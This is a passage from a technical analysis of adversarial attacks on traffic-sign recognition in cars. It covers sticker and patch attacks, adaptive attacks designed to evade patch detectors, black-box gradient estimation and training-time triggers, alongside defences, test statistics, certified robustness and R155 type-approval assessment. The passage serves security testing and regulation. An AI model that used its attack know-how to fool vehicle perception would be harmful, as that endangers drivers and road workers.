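One way to reduce the risk is to cap the car's acceleration after it reads a new sign. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h accepts a false limit of 80 km/h. If the speed control accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the car reaches 66 km/h after five seconds. With a cap of 0.5 metres per second squared, it reaches only 39 km/h, so the driver of car B would have much more time to notice. However, the car would also accelerate sluggishly whenever the limit really does rise, and some drivers will dislike this enough to switch the function off.

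The software could also apply plausibility rules. It might reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, or refuse to raise the speed by more than one normal step because of a single sign. It could also respond to an unexpectedly low limit by easing off the accelerator rather than braking, which reduces the chance of a rear-end collision. Strict rules will occasionally reject a genuine sign, particularly at roadworks, where large changes in the limit are normal. None of these measures helps when an attacker hides a sign for a lower limit, because the car continues at its old speed.

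Driver confirmation goes further, because the car shows the new limit and speeds up only after the driver presses a button. A false 80 then raises the car's speed only if the driver also makes a mistake. But nearly every request will be genuine, and a driver who has confirmed a thousand of them may confirm a false one outside a school out of habit. Confirmation also does not help when a sign is hidden, because the car then makes no request. The manufacturer would need to run trials with ordinary drivers, over weeks rather than an hour, before claiming much credit for confirmation. Car C cannot use this measure because it has no driver.

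### Detecting the pattern

Patch detectors search the image for regions that look like an adversarial pattern, so that the software can mask them or treat the reading as unreliable. Ma and colleagues tested several patch detectors, simpler image filters and ContraNet against DiffSign. ContraNet checks for a mismatch between the content of a picture and the features the network used to classify it.

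At high strength, most of the defences reduced the attack's success only partly, and one filter, which reduces the number of colour levels, did not reduce it at all. NAPGuard, a patch detector, seemed to have the weakest effect on the attack, but the system still detected 97 per cent of genuine signs with it switched on. For a manufacturer, the detection rate for genuine signs matters as much as the effect on the attack, since nearly all the signs a car passes are genuine.

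Detecting a patch leaves the car without a reliable reading of the sign. If the software masks the suspicious area, it may lose the real sign underneath, and an attacker who wanted to hide the sign has succeeded. Graffiti and ordinary stickers could have the same effect. Patch detection therefore works best with another source for the speed limit, such as the map.

### Training a more robust classifier

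The most widely used defence of the network itself is adversarial training. Developers create altered signs during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. With *w* for the network's weights, *S* for the set of changes they want to resist and *L* for the error, they look for the weights that minimise the average of

*max L(f(x + d; w), c) over all d in S*

Adversarial training takes a set of possible changes, *S*, finds the worst one for each image, and trains the network on the changed image. This makes training slower, can reduce accuracy on ordinary signs, and prepares the network mainly for changes like those in *S*.

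A study from August 2026 avoids adversarial examples altogether. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, had a vision-language model describe each type of sign in a sentence, such as "white sign, red border, number 50". A text encoder turned the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers. During training, two extra terms in the error pushed the network's image features towards the right description and its scores towards the similarities between sign names:

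*L = L(class) + λ L(description) + μ L(name)*

Setting both weights, λ and μ, to 1 gave the best results. Afterwards the developers discard the text components, so the network in the car is no larger or slower than before.

In a physical test, two printed bars stuck on a real 35 mph sign covered about 19 per cent of it. Four networks with ordinary training classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four networks with the new training did so in 12 of 16. The result is promising, but the test was very small, with four networks classifying one altered sign from four distances. The longest distance, 4.58 metres, is very short for a car.

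The results were more modest in the larger test on image collections. For printed patches, the new training improved accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points, about 4 on average. The networks still misread between 31 and 54 per cent of the attacked images. The largest gains, up to 13 points, came against shadows and natural-light interference such as sunlight, headlights and reflections. On ordinary signs, accuracy improved in seven of eight settings and fell by 0.23 points in the other.

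MohajerAnsari and colleagues also compared nine existing defences, and each lowered accuracy for at least one combination of attack, network and image collection. JPEG compression improved one network's accuracy on printed patches by 8.7 points but reduced its accuracy on shadows by 11.8. Random resizing lowered another network's accuracy on ordinary signs by 22.6 points, and averaging over noisy copies of the image lowered one network's by 71.8. A manufacturer that adds a filter after testing it against a single attack could easily make the car less safe. The comparison does not show that the new method is better than adversarial training, the usual defence, which was left out because every method had to train on unaltered signs only.

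The main weakness is the attacker. The researchers designed the patterns for the large test against two fixed networks, not against the ones they were defending, and left attackers with direct access to the defended network to future work. A real attacker could buy a car with the new classifier and keep trying patterns until one worked. That need not take long, since Ma and colleagues needed only 27 minutes of computing to generate a DiffSign attack. (Whether anyone can prove a limit on such attacks is a separate matter, which depends on certified defences.)

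Robust training is still worthwhile because it may block the easiest attacks, such as sticking a strip of electrical tape on a sign, which would otherwise keep the attack feasibility rating high.

### What remains for the three cars

Before treatment, the one-month attack scored 11 points, which gave high feasibility and risk values of 3, 4 and 5 for cars A, B and C. If all three manufacturers add a map check, require several matching readings and train the classifier well enough to stop attacks with tape, the attacker needs a place where the map lacks the speed limit or has the wrong one, such as roadworks. The engineers could then change the window of opportunity rating from easy to moderate, which brings the total to 14 points and the feasibility to medium. Because 14 is the lowest score in the medium band, they need a strong argument for the new rating.

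Car A marks a limit as uncertain when the camera and map disagree. Car B keeps the lowest reading, accelerates gently and asks the driver to confirm any increase. Car C has a second network and never lets a sign raise its speed above the mapped limit.

Attack feasibility returns to high if someone publishes a pattern that works on the model (last column of the table), because a layman who copies it within a day scores only the 4 points for the window of opportunity.

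| Car | Main harm that remains | Impact | Residual risk | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shows a false limit where the map has none | Moderate | 2 | 3 |
| B, if drivers check before confirming | Misses a lower limit at roadworks; the driver usually slows down | Moderate | 2 | 3 |
| B, if drivers confirm out of habit | Accelerates in a slow zone | Major | 3 | 4 |
| C, on all roads | Passes roadworks at the normal limit and kills a worker | Severe | 4 | 5 |
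| C, only on routes with verified limits and no roadworks | Slows for a false low limit and is hit from behind | Major | 3 | 4 |

TTVMA's sample policy allows a company to retain risks of 1 or 2. Under this policy, the manufacturer of car A could retain the remaining risk. The manufacturer of car B could too, but only with evidence that drivers really check. If someone published a working pattern, neither manufacturer could continue to retain the risk unless it had a further measure ready.

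The manufacturer of car C could not retain the risk in either version. An attack that took more than a month of searching would add 13 points, making feasibility very low and the risk value 2 even on all roads, but the published tests on production cars do not support a claim that the second network and the matching readings force an attacker to search that long. Without that evidence, the manufacturer would have to avoid the risk by taking speed limits only from verified data and keeping the car off roads where a temporary sign might matter. The risk would then depend on whoever maintains the data, and the car would be of little use whenever a road crew put out an unplanned sign.

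Another company could apply the same measures and get different numbers, because most car companies use their own adaptations of the TARA (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023, *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*). An assessor comparing two cars with a residual risk of 2 would have to read the scenarios and assumptions behind each rating.

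## Testing the classifier, and what can be proved about it

Paragraph 7.3.6 of R155 requires the manufacturer to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval, to verify that its security measures are effective. UNECE does not specify a number of tests, a list of attacks or a pass mark, but the authority must refuse approval if the testing was inadequate. Individual countries may have a pass mark, because each authority has to tell the others what minimum performance levels it has adopted.

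The paragraph concerns the measures, so a manufacturer that relies on a map check has to show that the check works. The obvious test is to run the same attacks with the check off and then on. If no printed pattern causes a misreading even with the check off, the comparison can't show whether the check works. The testers can then change the classifier's output in software, for example from a speed limit of 30 to 80, and watch what the car does. They don't need a working pattern for this and can repeat it hundreds of times on a test bench, but it shows only how the car handles a misreading, not how often one occurs.

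### What a test plan would contain

A test plan needs several kinds of attack, because a car may resist one and fail another. For a TSR system, a reasonable minimum would be stickers that hide a sign, stickers that change its value, posters that make a sign appear, a strip of tape, and an attack that uses light. The testers also need controls, including unaltered signs to show that the system reads them at all, and random patterns of the same size.

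A failed attack is evidence of resistance only if the testers built the attack correctly. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks they tested because the original developers had not released their code. They compared each rebuilt attack's success rate with the published rate on the same kind of network. Two were within about 3 percentage points, and the third was much higher, at 84.5 per cent against 60.5. An assessor should ask for this comparison.

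The choice of surrogate network also matters. Wang and colleagues designed every pattern on two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLO v5, and two attacks succeeded. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues worked only when designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other attack worked only when designed on YOLO v5. Testers using just one of these surrogates would have found one weakness and missed the other.

In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao tested an attack that needs no surrogate model. The attacker feeds images to the network, sees the label and confidence score, and estimates the gradient by changing a few pixels and measuring how the score moves. Over ten rounds on 200 images, the share of failed detections rose from 27 to 61 per cent. Random changes of the same average size did much less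 damage. The patterns produced by the attack were less effective against three other networks, where they did only slightly more damage than random changes.

A car's dashboard doesn't show the classifier's confidence score, so Gao's attacker would need a camera unit on a bench and a way to extract the score. The manufacturer has both and can easily include the attack in its tests. It should not copy the thesis's use of only three sign groups (prohibitory, mandatory and danger), because a 30 sign misread as 80 would still have counted as correct.

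Gao also placed two patches at random positions on each sign, without computing any pattern, and about 20 per cent of detections failed. A test plan that included only sophisticated attacks would miss such failures, which ordinary stickers can cause.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence can design the pattern to get past it. Suppose the car has a patch detector that gives each image an alarm score *A*. The testers can add that score to the function they minimise when designing the pattern:

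*L + k × A*

Here *L* measures how far the network is from the wrong answer, and *k* is the weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. A test that leaves out *A* measures how well the defence works against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

Some defences do well in ordinary tests because they make the network's gradients useless for finding a pattern that fools it, an effect called gradient masking. The network remains easy to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven depended on this effect. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Gao lists gradient masking among the defences that could make sign recognition more robust, which seems poor advice, because a manufacturer that followed it might get excellent test results with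 very little protection.

Two checks help to reveal a faulty attack. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one who works through a surrogate model, and an attack that can change the image without limit should succeed nearly every time. If either check fails, the attack is probably at fault, and its low success rate is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

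### Distance, light, speed and what counts as a success

Wang and colleagues started each run about 50 metres away, beyond the distance at which the car normally detected the sign, and used a meter to keep the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Recording such conditions lets others repeat the test. For an approval, a manufacturer would also need to test at road speeds, at night, in rain and under headlights, since the published car tests left out most of these conditions.

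Testers should count an attack as successful if the whole TSR system gives the wrong result at the time the result matters. The same researchers checked whether the car displayed a speed limit as it passed the sign, and whether it displayed a stop sign before reaching it. If the car controls its own speed, testers should also record that speed.

Another of their experiments shows that averages over single images can be very misleading. They attacked research networks they had full access to, measured success in six distance bands, and calculated the result for a car that remembers any sign it detects. The other two attacks they rebuilt are SIB and FTE.

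| Distance to the sign | Eykholt and colleagues | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average of the six bands | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, car with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

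The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues fooled the network almost every time beyond 20 metres, but it usually recognised the sign between 5 and 10 metres, and one recognition is enough for a car that remembers the signs it has seen. The FTE attack was least effective at 15 to 20 metres. A manufacturer that filmed the sign at a single distance could report almost any attack success rate, depending on the distance it chose, so the test plan should cover the car's whole approach to the sign.

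### How many runs are enough

Suppose a pattern has a probability *p* of fooling the car on each run. The chance of *n* runs without a success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper limit:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Runs, all without a successful attack | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
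| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An attack that fails in all three test runs could still succeed more than half the time. If it fails in every one of a larger number of runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

To show a rate below 1 per cent, a manufacturer needs 299 runs if none succeeds but 473 if one does. The plan should fix the number of runs and the permitted successes in advance, because testers who can keep adding runs will eventually get the figure they want.

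Wang and colleagues say they could not do more than 30 runs for each of their 30 combinations. Doing 299 runs of each would have meant 8,970 runs, or about 750 hours at five minutes a run. They tested only on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, so this would have taken 250 afternoons.

A cheaper plan draws the conditions at random. Ten patterns, two sign types, three speeds and three kinds of light make 180 combinations. If the attack fails in all of 299 runs spread randomly over these combinations, the manufacturer can conclude that the attack's average success rate is probably below 1 per cent. But if the attack always works in just one combination, the test has a 19 per cent chance of never trying it. An attacker who finds that combination will use it every time. The manufacturer should therefore also search deliberately for the worst case, on a bench or in simulation, and follow the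 search with runs on a track.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. On production cars, a given pattern tended either to keep working or to keep failing, so testing one pattern 299 times gives little evidence about the next pattern an attacker might print. Testing many patterns a few times each would usually be better.

Testing many patterns also produces evidence for the TARA. In the earlier example, each pattern took an attacker a day and a half, and a search of more than a month lowered the feasibility rating from high to low. If 59 different patterns all fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share that work is just under 5 per cent. At that limit, an attacker would need a little over 20 patterns on average, which would take just over 30 days. A manufacturer claiming a search of more than a month could therefore reasonably be asked for tests of about 60 patterns.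 The claim would still be weak, because with an average of 30 days, half of such attackers would succeed within about three weeks. It would also cover only attackers who use the methods the testers tried.

However many clean runs the testers record, the statistics apply only to the population from which they drew their attacks, which does not include an attack that someone invents next year. To rule out every attack pattern, including those nobody has thought of, the manufacturer would need a proof.

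### Checking a network exactly

Researchers can prove robustness bounds for neural networks when the changes to the input are small and precisely defined.

One approach is to check the network itself. A common kind of unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once it is settled which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, and linear functions are easy to minimise. For an image *x* of sign type *c*, the verification tool considers each wrong type *k* and looks for the smallest lead that the right answer can have over it:

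*m(k) = min [score of c − score of k] over all changes d in S*

If *m(k)* is positive for every wrong type *k*, none of the changes in *S* can alter the result. Any change that makes a lead negative is an adversarial example.

The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which can exceed a quadrillion for just fifty undecided units. Verification tools reduce the work by calculating a range for each unit's total. If the total lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for every permitted image, the unit is always on and the tool can treat it as settled. The tool has to split the problem into cases only for units whose range includes zero. Larger networks and larger permitted changes leave more units undecided, so the work can grow very quickly.

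VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included traffic signs in 2023. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks for Enhanced Traffic Sign Recognition* (Postovan and Eraşcu, 2023) describes the problems. The networks distinguish 43 German sign types and have between 905,000 and 1.7 million parameters. They are binarised (most of their weights can take only two values) so that they can run on small processors. The tools had eight minutes for each of 45 problems. Each problem allowed every pixel to change by up to a fixed limit, which was at most 15 brightness levels out of 255.

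Four of the seven tools could handle many of the problems, and those four solved between 6 and 36 each. A problem counted as solved whether the tool proved the sign safe or found a counterexample. Some tools also gave wrong answers or reported a counterexample without supplying it. An assessor should consider this before accepting a proof from a single tool.

Fifteen levels out of 255 is a change in brightness of about 6 per cent, whereas black tape on a white sign can change a pixel by more than 200 levels. A proof limited to fifteen-level changes would therefore not cover the tape, though it would be useful against someone who can add faint noise to the image inside the car.

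### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the standard version. The method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common answer. A small change to the original image hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much.

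The noise has a standard deviation σ. Let *p* be a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. The vote cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

*R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

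If σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius *R* is 0.58, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker could change each of the 3,072 values by about 0.01, less than three brightness levels out of 255, without affecting the result.

Suppose a sticker covers 10 by 10 pixels of the same image and changes each of the 300 values under it by 0.5. The total change is the square root of 300 × 0.25, or 8.7, which is 15 times the radius. The proof covers only changes within the radius, so it doesn't show whether this sticker would fool the classifier.

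More noise gives a larger radius but makes signs harder to read. The system also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, using the same arithmetic as for clean test runs. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and *R* is 3.8 times σ. For *R* to cover the sticker, σ would have to be about 2.3, which is more than twice the range from black to white and would make any sign invisible.

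### Certified defences against patches

A third kind of proof suits stickers better, because it holds however much the attacker changes the pixels within a small area. A well-known example, PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), masks different parts of the image and compares the classifier's predictions.

Suppose there are 36 masks, arranged so that a patch of the assumed size always lies entirely under at least one of them. The developer checks that the network classifies a clean test image correctly under each mask alone and under each pair of masks. If the network is right in all 666 cases, the image counts as certified.

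In use, the system classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the twice-masked versions of a copy give the same answer as that copy, the system outputs that answer. If no copy passes this test, it outputs the majority answer.

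The procedure works because one of the masks always removes the patch. The developer has already checked the image that remains, so a correct answer in the minority passes the second round. A wrong answer in the minority fails, because one of the second masks removes the patch and restores the correct answer. This holds whatever the attacker prints on the patch or knows about the network.

Xiang and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, against one square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images the system classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. Accuracy on images without a patch was 83.9 per cent. Signs come in fewer types and simpler shapes, so a sign classifier might do better, but the manufacturer would have to test that on its own images.

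### Why none of these proofs covers a real sign

If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills the classifier's input image, a square patch covering two per cent of the image has sides of only 8.5 centimetres. The two bars in the August 2026 test of a more robust classifier covered about 19 per cent of the sign, and one of the best-known early attacks used four separate stickers. The manufacturer has to assume a patch size without knowing what size an attacker will use. A developer can choose larger masks or allow for several patches, but then the masks hide more of the digits and certified accuracy falls.

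If *S* contained everything that someone could print on a poster that covers the whole sign, it would include a genuine 80 sign, which the classifier should not label as 30. A useful bound would have to cover every image that a person would still read as 30, and nobody has defined that set mathematically. An appearing attack has no original sign, so a proof that starts from an image of one does not apply.

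Robustness proofs usually cover images within a small radius of the original, or images altered only within a small patch. A shadow, a reflection or a projected image can fall outside both sets because it can strongly change a large part of the sign. Researchers can define sets for particular effects, such as a uniform change in brightness, but a proof for one effect doesn't carry over to another.

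A proof about the classifier also assumes that the detector has drawn a box in the right place. A pattern that shifts the box by a few pixels changes nearly every value the classifier receives, and if a pattern stops the detector from finding the sign, the classifier never runs. Certified detectors exist, such as ObjectSeeker (Xiang et al., 2023), which can prove for some objects that a patch cannot hide them. ObjectSeeker was built against hiding attacks, so a manufacturer would need another defence against false signs. The manufacturer would also need a proof that links the detector to the classifier.

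Computing time is the obstacle most likely to shrink. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. If one pass through the network takes 2 milliseconds, 36 masked copies take 72 milliseconds when the processor handles them one at a time. Smoothing with 1,000 copies would need 30,000 passes a second for a single sign. The manufacturer can't avoid this by doing the calculation only in the laboratory, because the guarantee covers only the system that takes the vote, not the plain network. Faster chips will reduce the computing time, but they won't help decide which changes *S* should contain.

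A manufacturer can still use these proofs if it states the set *S*. It can use them to compare two candidate networks fairly and to find which pairs of signs a network separates by the smallest margin. An assessor can learn almost nothing from the words "certified robust" in a test report that doesn't give *S*.

### Proving something about the car instead

A bound on the car's response may be easier to prove than a bound on the classifier, because the software that turns a speed limit into acceleration is small and contains no trained network. An engineer can assume that an attacker chooses the classifier's output at every moment, and prove that the rest of the software still keeps the car within certain bounds.

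Suppose the software caps acceleration at *a* after a new sign and never lets a sign raise the speed above the mapped limit *m*. A car that starts at a speed *v* no higher than *m* then has, after *t* seconds, a speed of at most

*min(v + a × t, m)*

With *v* at 30 km/h, *a* at 0.5 metres per second squared and *m* at 50 km/h, the speed control cannot take the car above 48 km/h within ten seconds. This limit holds for stickers, posters, projections and attacks not yet invented, because the proof does not depend on the image.

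The proof holds only if the map is right and the software measures position and speed correctly. It also does not cover harm caused by the car failing to react to a sign, such as a hidden 50 sign at roadworks. But for the danger that a false sign makes a car accelerate, it is stronger evidence than any available bound on the classifier, and a technical service could check it without seeing the network's weights.

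### Fifty requirements and a trial audit

Assessors have had little guidance on how to examine a trained network. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues argued that R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 do not address what is specific to AI, and proposed 50 requirements to fill the gap. They worked for the parts supplier ZF, the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik and the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. The full list is in the BSI's project report, *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022).

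The requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over the system's whole life. Some apply to the entire vehicle function and others only to the network. The researchers rate how strongly they recommend each requirement at each of the four risk levels of ISO 26262, from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D, so that an auditor can select those that suit the application. For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies any parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

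The researchers compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic-sign assistant for the trial, mainly because it was easy to audit and attack. Like car A, the assistant only displays signs. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on the German sign collection and tried three of the 50 requirements.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7: performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | About 79%: fail |
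| 7, with an attack as the worst case | Accuracy above 90% under a digital attack on every pixel | About 21%: fail |
| 30: training, test and evaluation images are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Pass |
| 33: the model's decisions can be explained | Heat maps for 60 images of each sign type | Pass |

The trial showed that an auditor can turn a general requirement into a test with a clear result, but that much depends on the auditor's choices. Alagarswamy and colleagues describe the 90 per cent threshold as an example and say that domain experts would have to justify a real one. They rate requirement 7 as highly testable but in need of major work to adapt to each application. The test is easy to run once somebody has decided what the worst case is and how much error to allow, but R155 leaves both decisions open.

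The 21 per cent figure comes from an attack with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets every pixel change by almost a third of the full range. A smaller budget would have given a better score. The researchers had also trained the network without altered or distorted images, so it was fairly easy to attack. They acknowledge that physical attacks are a larger threat than this digital one and that testing against them is more important.

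The network passed requirement 33 but failed badly under attack, so the pass is weak evidence about security. The heat maps showed that the network based its decisions mostly on the centre of the image, where the symbol or number is. That rules out a network that recognises signs by their background, but a sticker that turns a 3 into an 8 also changes the centre.

The trial did not include the detector, the memory or the car. Alagarswamy and colleagues planned to test more of the requirements, to use real hardware, and to audit systems that industry operates. Gao proposes that manufacturers should have to evaluate adversarial robustness in depth before they apply for type approval, but does not suggest a threshold.

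### The BSI guidelines and the UN working party

BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the 50-requirement project as a first step towards a technical guideline. According to B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to produce concrete test criteria and recommendations. The BSI wanted industrial partners for this work because, as one of its department heads says in eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, "testing standards cannot be developed on paper". BSI slides from June 2023 still described the important automotive regulations as largely without AI-specific features (BSI, 2023).

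In January 2025 the office took its work to the UN working party responsible for R155. BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) concerns deriving security requirements for an AI system in a vehicle and evaluating them in practice. The evaluation was straightforward in the trial audit, but choosing the worst case and threshold was difficult, so guidance on deriving requirements addresses the harder part of the problem. However, process guidelines need not set a pass mark, and without one, two manufacturers could follow the same process and arrive at different thresholds.

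The guidelines did not change paragraph 7.3.6. UNECE's agenda, *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, lists them under artificial intelligence in vehicles, an item for exchanging views. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN forum above the working party had already recommended in June 2024 that AI systems be validated and assessed before deployment, but that recommendation is too general to determine how many posters a technical service should print for testing.

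Other bodies have since offered their own methods. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) proposes evaluating an AI component under SESIP, a certification scheme for the security of connected devices. The evaluation would cover the model and its weights, the processing before and after it, its interfaces and its update mechanism, all in one defined configuration. A supplier could show the same certificate to several vehicle makers, but it would not be an R155 approval, and each maker would still have to test what its own car does with the component's output. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the BSI also published a draft audit framework for trustworthy AI in general, open for comment until 31 August 2026.

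The UN does not seem close to adopting a common test for sign classifiers. In January 2026, its informal group on AI reported progress on terms and definitions and on a collection of use cases, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*. Canada's representative encouraged the experts to engage with industry and not to consider regulation mature enough yet.

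## The approval decision

Paragraph 5.1 of R155 allows an authority to approve only vehicle types that satisfy the regulation. Paragraphs 5.1.1 to 5.1.4 set out what the authority checks in documents, what it tests on a vehicle and when it must refuse approval. None of them mentions trained networks, so an assessor has to work out what these general rules require of a TSR system.

### The checks on paper

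Under paragraph 5.1.1, the authority or its technical service checks documents to verify that the manufacturer has taken five kinds of measures. The right-hand column lists what an assessor might look for in the part of the file on the TSR system.

| The manufacturer must | For a TSR system |
|---|---|
| Collect and verify information through the supply chain | Who trained the network, on what images, and what the vehicle maker checked for itself |
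| Document the risk assessment, tests and mitigations | An attack path for an altered sign, with evidence for each rating |
| Build appropriate security measures into the design | The map check, the rule for conflicts, any limit on acceleration |
| Detect and respond to possible attacks | An alert when the camera and map disagree, and a way to change cars already sold |
| Log data that helps to detect and analyse attacks | The image, the reading and the mapped limit at the time of a disagreement |

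The supply-chain check has a known weakness. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), through which EU member states cooperate on cybersecurity, warned that type approval does not sufficiently protect against suppliers hiding malicious functions in their products under government pressure. In a classifier, the hidden function could be a trigger planted during training. Contracts and test reports would not reveal it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing Autonomous Vehicles and AI* that researchers have no dependable way to find such a trigger in a finished network.

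For an altered sign, the last two rows are the hardest to satisfy. The camera and software work as designed during the attack, so a fault log would contain nothing unusual. The Italian ministry gives a circular buffer, a memory that overwrites its oldest data, as an example of a forensic measure. A car could save the buffer's contents whenever the camera's reading differs from the map. But at roadworks missing from the map, the car has nothing to compare the sign with and may never record the attack.

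The ministry's criteria allow a manufacturer to place its detection measures outside the car, for example on its servers, and to protect the rest of the fleet after the first attack has happened. The manufacturer could therefore compare what many cars read at the same spot, though this would not protect the first car to pass the sign.

### The test on a vehicle

The authority or technical service must also test a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented (5.1.2). It tests a sample of these measures, focusing mainly on risks that the manufacturer rated high. A manufacturer that rates altered signs as a low risk therefore makes testing for them less likely. An assessor can correct for this by also sampling low ratings that depend on a single assumption, such as that an attack would take more than a month.

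The approval team has little time for these tests. The Italian procedure allows at most three days to review the documents and two to repeat tests on the vehicle, normally with help from outside experts. At five minutes a run, the team could do 192 runs in two eight-hour days. If it spent them all on one altered sign and the attack never worked, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate would be about 1.5 per cent. But the team also has to test the rest of the car's security. In one hour it could do 12 runs, and if the attack never worked in those, the upper limit would be 22 per cent.

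The authority's own test can therefore confirm that a measure exists and works at least some of the time, but evidence of how well it works has to come from the manufacturer's tests. The team could sensibly use the hour to feed false readings to the software, first with the map data and then without it, and check the car's speed and the log. The team could also bring a printed pattern that the manufacturer has not seen. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend keeping audit tests unpublished, because developers otherwise tune their models to pass them.

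### When the authority must refuse

An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has failed to meet any of the requirements for vehicle types in paragraph 7.3. Paragraph 5.1.3 singles out four failures:

- The risk assessment was not exhaustive, for example because it left out risks related to the threats in Part A of Annex 5.
- The manufacturer did not protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, or its mitigations were not proportionate.
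- It did not secure any parts of the vehicle set aside for aftermarket software and data.
- It did not test its security measures sufficiently before approval.

The fifth ground for refusal, in paragraph 5.1.4, is that the manufacturer did not supply enough information for the authority to assess the vehicle's cyber security.

These paragraphs require an "exhaustive" search for risks but only proportionate protection against them. They do not require a formal proof or a component free of known vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can therefore still qualify if it identifies a weakness it cannot remove and reduces the risk by other means, but not if it leaves the weakness out of the assessment.

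The power to refuse approval for insufficient information could matter a great deal for a classifier. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that auditors need full access to a network to study the worst case, and that a trustworthy independent body should have this access in confidence. Without such access, an R155 assessor can hardly check a claim that the classifier resists printed patterns, but can still check a limit built into the speed control.

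### The case for approval

R155 requires manufacturers to manage risk rather than eliminate it, and every modern car has known weaknesses. If authorities had to refuse approval because of a known weakness in one component, they could not approve cars with keyless entry or satellite navigation.

Keyless entry is vulnerable to relay attacks. One thief stands near the owner's key with an antenna, another stands by the car, and their equipment passes radio signals between key and car so that the car responds as if the key were beside it. Encryption does not prevent this, because the equipment relays genuine messages. Francillon, Danev and Čapkun (2011), in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, tested ten models from eight manufacturers, and the attack worked on all of them. Thieves also use the attack, and in 2017 West Midlands Police in England released video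 of two men stealing a car this way from outside its owner's house.

False signals can mislead satellite positioning. Zeng and colleagues (2018, *All Your GPS Are Belong to Us*) built a portable transmitter for about $223 and devised a way to send false positions that matched the shape of the surrounding roads. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 participants followed the altered directions to the wrong destination.

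UNECE lists both weaknesses in Annex 5, as false positioning messages (entry 4.1) and the manipulation of remote keys (16.1). The annex requires manufacturers to mitigate these threats but not to remove the functions. New cars in the EU still have both functions, and manufacturers need R155 approval to sell these cars.

Supporters of approval can add two more arguments. First, approval under R155 applies to the vehicle, not the classifier, and a map check, a limit on acceleration or an attentive driver can limit the harm from a misread sign. Second, anyone with a spanner or a can of paint can already remove or deface a sign, which endangers every driver on the road, and refusing to approve the car would not reduce that danger.

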